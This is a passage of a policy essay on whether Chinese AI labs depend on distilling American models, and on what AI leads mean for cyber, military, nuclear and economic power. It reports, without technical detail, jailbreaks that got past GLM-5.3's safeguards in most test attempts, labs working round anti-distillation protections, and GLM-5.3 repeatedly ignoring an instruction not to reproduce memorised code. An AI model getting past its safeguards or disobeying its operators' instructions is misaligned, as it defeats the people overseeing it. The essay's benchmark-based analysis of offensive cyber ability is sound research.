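A controlled experiment would settle much of the argument. A laboratory would train two models that differ only in that one model's training data excludes all American model outputs, then compare the results. No Chinese laboratory has published such a comparison for a frontier model, and it would be expensive.

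DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which is strong evidence that the company did not need OpenAI's reasoning traces to build a reasoning model. But that version started from a model trained on a vast amount of web text, and by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT. Any company, including American ones, would find it nearly impossible to remove all of that text from its training data.

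DeepSeek's description of V4's training leaves open whether the model learned partly from American ones. The company first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, teaching each to imitate good examples and then improving it with GRPO. It then distilled these specialists into a single model. Because the teachers in that last stage were DeepSeek's own models, "distillation" in a Chinese technical report need not involve an American model. But the company describes the examples used at the start only as high-quality and specific to each field. They could have come from human experts, older DeepSeek models or Claude.

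Microsoft trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model from scratch without distillation, or learning from other companies' models, and it scored 97% on a competition mathematics test. High scores are therefore possible without distillation. But Microsoft has far more money and chips than DeepSeek, and distillation is most valuable to a laboratory that lacks both.

### Held-out tests and new capabilities

DeepSeek V4 fell much further behind GPT-5.5 on private benchmarks than on public ones. This suggests that public benchmarks may overstate V4's abilities, but it doesn't show whether V4 got them by imitating an American model. A model that had mainly learned to reproduce familiar answers would show this pattern, but so would one whose developers had trained it on public test questions without using an American model. An original but weaker model would also fall behind on harder tasks.

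A Chinese model that could do something before any American model would be stronger evidence of original innovation, because it could not have copied that ability from an American one. There are a few candidates. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that K3 became the first open model to beat every closed one in a blind coding comparison when it topped Arena's web development ranking in July. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives Moonshot's figures for SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, as 42% for K3 and 35% for Claude Fable 5. ByteDance's Seedance has been among the most capable video generators.

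Ranking first on these tests is a lower bar than developing a new kind of ability. American models could already build websites and carry out long programming jobs, though they scored somewhat lower. The SWE-Marathon comparison is also flawed because on 35% of the tasks, Fable 5 triggered a safeguard that can pass a request to a weaker model, as Moonshot disclosed. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview three months before K3 came out, though few outsiders could use it.

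On Epoch AI's combined index, no Chinese model led at any time from 2023 to the end of 2025. The dependence hypothesis predicts this, but a laboratory that copied nothing would also trail if it had a tenth of the compute. A model that leads on one test may still have been heavily distilled from another, because reinforcement learning can take a student model past its teacher in a particular field. Only a clear lead across many abilities would be hard to explain under the dependence hypothesis, and no Chinese model has had one.

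### What resemblance can show

Ostrovsky recalls that some users found an early DeepSeek model calling itself ChatGPT. This does not prove that DeepSeek deliberately copied ChatGPT, because conversations with ChatGPT are all over the internet, and a model can pick up the name from them without its developers intending it. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from the same books and code.

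More specific similarities are better evidence of copying. If a Chinese model began making an unusual mistake only after the release of the one American model that made it, coincidence would be unlikely. Account records such as Anthropic's are stronger evidence still, because they show who asked for the answers and when.

Even proof that a laboratory had used the outputs of American models, which Chinese researchers often acknowledge, would leave open the main question of how good its model would have been without them. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a larger gap without distillation. Matching text between models cannot test this claim, because nobody has built the version without distillation.

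### Researchers and citations

If China depended on foreign training for its best scientists, anti-distillation measures would not affect that dependence. The evidence suggests that it is declining. Ostrovsky cites a Stanford analysis finding that more than half of the researchers behind R1 had never left China to study or work. Judging by who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, China also produces far more top AI researchers than the United States. Many still move to America, and the vast majority of those who go to American institutions tend to stay, according to Epoch AI. But the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022.

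These figures support the view that Chinese laboratories can do original work. They don't show that a given model is original, because a researcher educated entirely in Beijing could still train a model on Claude's answers. They also make the two countries' achievements harder to separate, since some of the people who produced American breakthroughs learned their mathematics in China.

Citations offer a rougher measure of where ideas come from. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. They compared the number of joint papers and citations between each pair of countries with the number expected by chance, given how much each country published and cited overall. Joint papers and citations between the United States and China both grew, but from 2000 onwards they fell further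 below the expected numbers, which means the two research communities were drawing apart well before the chip controls.

That fits growing Chinese independence better than growing reliance, at least in published science. But the study combined citations in both directions, so its totals don't show which country learned more from the other. Its AI papers also stop a year before ChatGPT appeared, and citations don't capture cases where a company trains on a model's answers.

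In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌 (Waves), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China could not remain a follower forever. He also said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. DeepSeek's own work gives his remarks some credibility, because it had published MLA two months earlier and released R1 six months later. But the interview is weak evidence about the company today, which by Anthropic's count was using Claude heavily in July 2026.

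### The slowdown of November 2026

Cutting off Chinese laboratories' access to American models is the most direct test of whether they are innovating or imitating, and in the autumn of 2026 American companies and officials came close to running it. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. By late November, people close to two of China's leading laboratories said the laboratories were having trouble.

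Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but it missed that date and instead released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, according to The Business Times. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too. DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that losing distillation completely could increase their lag to nine months, from between three and six, as reported in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

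The DeepSeek estimate gives a rough value of *s*. The lag would grow by three to six months, but the report doesn't give a period. If the growth took a year, *s* would be between 0.25 and 0.5, meaning that DeepSeek would lose a quarter to a half of its rate of progress. If it took two years, *s* would be half as large. The longer lag could also come from a single setback, after which DeepSeek would keep pace again at the greater distance. The estimate is a second-hand account of an internal guess, but it comes from people with unusually good knowledge of what they were getting from American models.

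The slowdown is a seriously flawed natural experiment because the new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect soon after the safeguards began to have an effect. If a model is late, the cause could be the rule, the safeguards, or ordinary trouble in training a model four times as large as its predecessor.

The chip rule matters most for Moonshot. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later") cites a report that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in developing K3. Moonshot had already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and it forecasts that the interval between its major releases could double if it loses all its computing abroad, which would put Kimi K4 around mid-2027. This forecast is evidence that Moonshot depends on American chips. News reports presented that problem together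 with dependence on American models, about which the forecast provides almost no evidence.

The timing helps a little to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, with a grace period for existing suppliers, so it is unlikely to explain most of the delay to a model due that month. Z.ai's sources blamed the safeguards for the missed date and the chip rule for a possible further delay into 2027. But the order of events isn't conclusive, because companies may have changed their plans before the rule took effect, as Moonshot's cancelled deal suggests.

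Access was also not fully cut. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot had switched to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Moonshot still thought American outputs were worth having, which suggests that those outputs were useful. But because Moonshot found a substitute, the observed slowdown is smaller than a complete cut-off would cause.

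Comparing companies would be more informative than studying one alone. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that uses Chinese chips, so the chip rule should slow it less than it slows Moonshot, which rents its training capacity abroad. If both slowed equally over the next year, the likelier cause would be the loss of distillation, whereas if Moonshot slowed much more, it would be the chip rule. The comparison would still be imperfect, since Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers.

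### How much the evidence should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh evidence that fits both hypotheses to some extent. Call the hypothesis of heavy dependence D and that of near-independence I. After seeing evidence E, their relative odds are

P(D | E) / P(I | E) = [P(D) / P(I)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | I)].

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The figures below are illustrative.

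Suppose someone thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely and then learns that GLM-5.5 is late. If stronger safeguards had been the only change, they might put the chance of a delay at 80% under D and 20% under I. The likelihood ratio would be 4, and their confidence in D would rise from 50% to 80%. But the chip rule and the size of the model make a delay fairly likely even if Z.ai hardly needs American outputs. If the chance under I is raised to 50% to account for this, the ratio falls to 1.6 and confidence in D rises only to about 62%.

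Suppose the same person then learns that American laboratories have adopted Chinese methods. They might give this an 80% chance under I and 50% under D, since a dependent laboratory can still have good ideas. The ratio is 0.625, and 1.6 × 0.625 = 1, which puts them back where they started. Repeating the calculation separately for MLA, GRPO and DeepSeek's small experts would overstate the evidence about China. All three came from one company, so after the first, the others are less surprising.

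The evidence would be cleaner and much stronger if American companies effectively blocked distillation for a year, Chinese laboratories kept enough compute, and their lag on held-out tests did not grow. If this outcome had a 10% chance under heavy dependence (D) and a 60% chance under I, observing it would reduce the probability of heavy dependence from 50% to about 14%.

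## Military and cyber power

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can download DeepSeek or Kimi now, whether or not Chinese laboratories could have built them unaided. The PLA can keep running these models even if American companies stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American ones. But a model has no military effect until someone adapts it to a task, and much of that work has little to do with how good the model is.

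### From a model to a fielded system

American forces don't automatically get access to the best American models. They buy closed models from private companies, which may attach conditions, whereas the PLA can run an open-weight model without asking its developer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

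The force then has to adapt the model, because a general-purpose model contains little information about a particular navy's radars or reporting formats. AsiaOne reported that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article on the same review, adds that the researchers wanted small, specialised models that run locally. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps with this, but for a narrow task, good examples may help more than a few months of general progress. The PLA has few combat records to learn from because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

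Secret data has to stay on protected computers, which favours models that an armed force can install itself. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running Z.ai's August model at 217 gigabytes, too much for a laptop but manageable for a well-equipped server. That much computing is harder to provide on a ship or a drone. Remler (2026) judged in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment, according to 虎嗅网's summary of the report. A lead in the largest models matters least where power and space are short, though a lead in chips still helps there.

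Connecting a model to sensors and weapons usually takes much longer than installing it, because engineers have to feed it data from equipment that different companies built in different decades and then test whether it behaves reliably. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Such behavior would be harder to tolerate in a system that helps a commander choose targets than in a software company's programming assistant.

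Finally, people have to change how they work. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, grew into a system that helps staff choose and track targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in repeated exercises. Eventually about 20 people did targeting work comparable to what some 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps achieved this through years of practice, using image-recognition software far less capable than today's frontier models.

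A simple sum shows how these delays interact with the gap between laboratories. If Chinese models trail American ones by L months, and the two armed forces take A_C and A_U months to put a new model into service, the gap between the models they actually use is

G = L + A_C − A_U.

If Chinese laboratories trail American ones by six months and both militaries take two years to adopt a model, the models the PLA uses are six months behind. If the PLA needs only 18 months, the gap disappears, and if it needs three years, the gap grows to 18 months. A month of laboratory lead therefore matters as much as a month saved in testing or procurement. It seems quite possible for two bureaucracies to differ by a year or more in how fast they adopt a technology, and that difference could easily outweigh a lag of four to six months.

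### What the two armed forces are known to be doing

The most detailed public evidence on the Chinese side comes from procurement notices, which two US House committees collected for a joint report in November 2026. In October 2024 the Chinese military sought Z.ai's GLM models for an office network, where staff could adapt them for local use, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attack and defence, and wanted the model to support "intelligent penetration".

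*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) mentions other, more mundane plans for software development on isolated networks, medical records and advice to doctors. A notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the system arrived or worked. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. According to IANS, the committees inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of contact with Z.ai. Their report did not describe the conversations.

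The US military has bought commercial models more openly. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its military and civilian staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. These purchases are weak evidence of military effect, since much of the work on such a platform is likely to be drafting and summarising.

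Public records are not enough to determine which military is ahead in using AI. They do show that the PLA was buying language models by late 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, without waiting for a Chinese model to match the best American one. For an office network or a training range, a model that is good enough and free to modify may be preferable to a better one that a foreign company controls.

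### How far behind China is in cyber attack

Cyber operations skip many of these steps. An attack on a computer network consists largely of reading and writing code, which language models already do, and it needs no new aircraft or missile. Better models should matter sooner in cyber operations than in any other military field, and this is also the field with the best measurements.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, just after its launch. One of their tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. All 41 of its tasks concern V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The agencies also used a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack has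 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table also includes the American average on ExploitBench, as reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
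| Simulated attacks completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 had come within three points of the leader on a general index that same month, so a general ranking can be a poor guide to military usefulness. The most informative contrast is in code execution, where K3 succeeded in none of its 41 attempts and the American models succeeded about half the time. K3's result would be unlikely if its true success rate on such tasks were above about 7%.

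The results of the simulated attack are harder to interpret. Some steps may be much harder than others, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean K3 did 60% as much as the American models. The network also had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But K3 did finish the whole attack once. In a separate test, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long tasks, though K3 had no verified successes on the firm's hardest set.

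A model with a low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far. Repeated attempts help less against a real network, because each failure may alert the defenders.

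Before K3's release, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber security by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure came from short tasks that test one skill at a time, and the seven-month figure came from simulated attacks that require long planning. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

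A Chinese model came close within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported a score of 54% on ExploitBench. Its figures seem credible, since both Z.ai and the two governments' testers measured 24% for the older GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's attack-code ability, finds IPA's AI safety body").

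GLM-5.3 was close to the best American model of April. In Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stricter rules for open-weight models, but NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, independently estimated a lag of about four months. GLM-5.3 was probably well behind the best American models of October. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios in Irregular's simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set.

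The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House China committee, concluded that Washington could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cyber security. Narrowing the gap from six months to four or five is a modest change, but it matters more because American models gained the ability to build complete attacks with little human help in the months that China has just caught up on.

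### What a lag buys

The value of a lag in cyber ability depends on how quickly the leader repairs its own systems. Suppose American models uncover a set of flaws on the first day, and defenders patch half of those still open every three months. The share open after t months is

q = (1/2)^(t/3).

In an illustrative case, a rival that arrives four months later finds 40% of the flaws still open, one that arrives six months later finds 25%, and one that arrives a year later finds about 6%. A lead of a few months can therefore be worth having even if the rival is certain to catch up.

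An attacker may need only one flaw, however. If any of ten such flaws would let an attacker into a network, and each independently has a one-in-four chance of still being unpatched, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%. Even after a year, when only one flaw in 16 remains unpatched, the chance is about 48%. The lead therefore protects organisations that patch nearly everything much better than it protects those that patch at an average rate. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed.

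Anthropic tried to use such a lead for defence when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the episode, reports that the organisations given access through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. At the illustrative patching rate, about a third of the flaws defenders knew of on the first day would still have been open by then.

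The real proportion could be higher, since Glasswing's members were still finding flaws during those months, and finding a flaw is quicker than getting every hospital and power company to install the repair. Chinese companies also benefit, because they run much of the same software and a patch for a common browser or operating system protects them. A government that left a flaw unpatched in order to spy on China would leave its own citizens exposed to it.

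Beijing nevertheless treated the models as a threat. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. But a foreign government cannot tell whether those with access to a restricted model are using it only to repair their own systems.

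When the follower publishes its weights, the end of the head start also gives the same abilities to anyone who downloads them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and nobody can withdraw downloaded copies. These abilities help defenders, including those Anthropic did not select, but they also help criminals. Attackers breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, a model some way behind the frontier was good enough to help breach banks.

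Cryptography offers a more recent and possibly more important case of early warning. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that the companies' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both brought forward their own move to the newer US post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They said the findings did not affect those standards.

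Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The US government therefore learned of the problem before the public did and could choose which allies to brief in detail. A government with early warning can protect its most important secrets first. It could also look for ways to read other countries' messages, though there is no public evidence that the US has done so.

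This warning may be more valuable than a list of software flaws, because replacing encryption across a government takes years. Unlike patching, however, replacing encryption does not protect messages that another state has already recorded, which that state may be able to read if it later learns to exploit the weakness. Chinese mathematicians also learned from the disclosure that there is a weakness to find, which makes searching for it more worthwhile.

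### Easy to copy or hard to copy

Scholars of military technology disagree about how long such advantages usually last. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require new kinds of training and command, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet some long-established militant groups never adopted it because it didn't fit how they were organised.

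In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, an enabling technology with many uses, rather than to a single weapon. He argued that if civilian companies drive its development, it should spread quickly and the first country to have it should keep only a short lead. Uses that only armed forces need would spread more slowly. The advantage would then go to the force that reorganised best, which might not belong to the country that invented the technology.

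Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli expect imitation to be much harder. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that modern weapons contain so many interacting parts that blueprints are no longer enough to copy them. Much of the knowledge comes from decades of designing, testing and repairing such systems, and a spy can't steal it in a file. Before the First World War, Germany followed Britain fairly quickly in building battleships like HMS *Dreadnought*. China found it much harder to match the American F-22 fighter, despite a large industrial base and extensive cyber espionage.

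Downloadable models fit Horowitz's account better because a file of weights is the finished product, whereas someone who steals the blueprint for a jet engine still has to build the engine. The speed of Z.ai's progress also counts against extending the Gillis' argument to models themselves. Z.ai had to build its own model, GLM-5.3, and came close to Mythos within about five months of Mythos's announcement, though distillation may have helped.

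Their argument is stronger for the system around the model. A drone swarm that shares targets while an enemy jams its radios depends on sensors, engines, secure communications and crews who have practised together, none of which a military can get by downloading a better planner. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese defence journals, found that Chinese experts worried about their own armed forces' data, networks and testing. So the two theories fit different parts of military AI. AI for cyber attack should spread fastest, because the model is most of the system, and AI for submarine warfare should spread much more slowly.

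Open weights can also narrow the gap in the opposite direction, since the US military could in principle download a Chinese model, but it has reasons not to. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may miss. The same concern should apply to any armed force that runs a rival's model.

### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit what superiority in other weapons can achieve. A state deters a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. The United States and China both have such forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025, far fewer than the United States had but enough to destroy many cities. Better planning software would not make it safe for either country to conquer the other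 or threaten its survival.

AI would change this only if it helped one side destroy or disable nearly all of the other's weapons in a first strike. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, five launchers survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Even at 99% per launcher, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. An attack that would be extraordinarily successful in conventional war could still leave the other side able to destroy several of the attacker's cities.

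The assumption of independence matters because a cyber attack that disabled the network carrying launch orders might stop many missiles at once. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI that combined satellite, radar and underwater data would make this easier still. But a lead of a few months in AI would rarely be enough to exploit these weaknesses, because the attacker would also need the satellites and undersea sensors, and would have to trust an untested plan on its first use. The defender can also respond with decoys, more launchers or backup communications.

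Nuclear deterrence gives much less protection against smaller harms. A threat to start a nuclear war over stolen files or a hacked port would be hard to believe. Political scientists have long argued that nuclear stalemate can make limited conflicts more likely, because each side expects the other to avoid escalation. A lead in AI could therefore affect espionage, sabotage or a fight over Taiwan's sea lanes, even if each country could still destroy the other.

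A state may fear for its nuclear deterrent before a rival can threaten it. If Beijing believed that American AI might soon locate its mobile missiles or penetrate its command system, it could build more warheads or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack. Either response could make an accidental war more likely, even if the American capability never worked.

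## Economic strength and influence over other countries

A lead in AI should affect economies more slowly than it affects cyber security. Someone attacking a computer network needs little besides a model and a target, but a car factory or a hospital has to change much of its daily work before AI makes it more productive. That gives the trailing country time to catch up, and it may even gain more from AI than the leader if it puts slightly weaker models to better use.

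### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest case for this possibility in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology furthest through its economy gains more power than the country that invents it. Such technologies, which include steam power, electricity and computing, keep improving for decades. Almost every industry can use them, but each use requires further inventions and new skills. American factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their production lines around small motors, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

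Many scholars had argued instead that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting most of the profits before others catch up. If they are right, a lead in frontier models is valuable in itself, because AI is the new industry.

Ding tests the two accounts on the years from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the world in chemistry and made most of its synthetic dyes, so the older account predicts that Germany should have become the leading economic power, but the United States did. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that factories could build guns, sewing machines and bicycles from interchangeable parts. British engineers had pioneered many of these tools, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and standardized parts such as screws, so the methods spread from one industry to the next.

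The case is suggestive but not decisive, because the United States also had more people, land and natural resources than Germany. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates imply that income per person grew by about 1.8% a year in the United States and 1.6% in Germany between 1870 and 1913. Many things besides machine tools could explain a difference that small.

The main objection to applying Ding's theory to AI is that AI, unlike electricity, can help invent things. AI models already help write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors. If frontier models can also discover drugs or materials, the country that has them first could gain a series of inventions before the follower has a comparable model. The more that automated research widens the lead, the less a follower can make up through diffusion.

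Small differences in quality can also matter a great deal without automated research. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, puts Chinese models at about 90% of the capabilities of American ones. If a model's economic value were proportional to its ability, China would need only about 11% more adoption to match the United States. But in a 20-step job that fails if any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. A company might trust the first model with the job but prefer human workers to the second. China's best chance is in work where a good-enough answer will do, such as routine customer service.

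### Adoption in China and the United States

In August 2025, China's State Council, or cabinet, launched AI Plus, a plan to raise adoption of new AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These targets may be easier to meet than they sound, since someone with an AI assistant on a phone could count as a user without becoming any more productive.

Luong reports that the Chinese government also subsidises the use of models, and that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half. Yet data centres in those regions were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, so the government seems to find it easier to subsidise computing than to create demand for it.

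Factories may be China's biggest opportunity. A factory that uses a small model to inspect its products also collects pictures of defects, which engineers can use to improve the model. Luong thinks this cycle could give China an advantage that chip controls barely affect, because the models need little computing power. Nvidia researchers she cites estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier ones. In one Guangdong factory, AI working with high-definition cameras reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than one million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

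That saving is useful but not large, and it is harder to find evidence that factory data is making Chinese models better than foreign ones. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". A factory's pictures of faulty circuit boards help the rest of the economy only if the factory shares them, and it may prefer to keep them from competitors.

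China installs far more industrial robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new ones in China in 2024, or 54% of the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Part of the difference is due to the size of Chinese manufacturing. In 2023 China had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and the United States had 295. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so these figures are a better measure of how quickly Chinese factories buy machines than of how much AI they use.

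Estimates of how many American businesses use AI depend on what the survey asks and who answers. In mid-2025 about 9% of firms told the US Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Late that year the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. The Census Bureau counts all firms equally, whatever their size, while McKinsey surveyed managers in many countries, often at large companies.

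Comparisons of individual users are also unclear. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese used generative AI. But China had officially counted 515 million users by June 2025, more than a third of its population. Microsoft's estimate relies partly on data from its own software, so it may miss many people who use Chinese apps.

Ding told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. In a 2023 article, he argued that common assessments of Chinese technology put too much weight on research and too little on how widely firms use the results. Under his theory, China could overcome a lag in models by using AI more widely, but he doubts that it is well placed to do so.

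The American gains are still hard to find. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Companies spend most of the construction money on imports, which add to other countries' output. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Ding's theory predicts slow gains in the early years of a general-purpose technology, but gains would also be slow if AI turned out to be less useful than investors expect.

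### How dependence becomes leverage

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a joint review of Ding's book that includes Daniel Drezner's essay "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". The diffusion of technology can explain why one economy outgrows another, but a government can also gain power by controlling something that others need.

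Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how trade can produce that control. International networks for money and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because participants want to connect where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, sanctions led SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

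A threat to cut off a service is only as strong as the damage it would do. A rough formula for that damage is

C = (V − A) × T + S,

where V is the monthly value of the service to the customer, A is the monthly value of the best substitute, T is the length of the cut-off in months and S is the cost of switching. Suppose a government agency gets $10 million a month of value from an American model. Losing it for a year with no substitute would cost $120 million. If the agency could switch to a Chinese open-weight model nine-tenths as good for $5 million, the damage would be only $17 million. Chinese open-weight models can therefore weaken American leverage over other countries even when they give Beijing none.

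The amount of leverage also depends on what a country supplies.

| Supplied | What the supplier can do later | Main suppliers | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Refuse new chips, parts and software support | US companies, with factories in Taiwan | Strong but slow |
| Cloud access | End the service | Mostly US companies | Strong and immediate |
| Hosted models | End access, change the model or record requests | US and Chinese companies | Immediate, but weaker where there are good substitutes |
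| Downloadable weights | Withhold later versions | Mostly Chinese companies | Weak |

Chips keep working after supplies are cut off, but a country needs more of them to expand its data centres. American officials pressed for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and G42 agreed to do so before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. An important foreign company gave up Chinese suppliers to secure American technology, which is a clear example of leverage.

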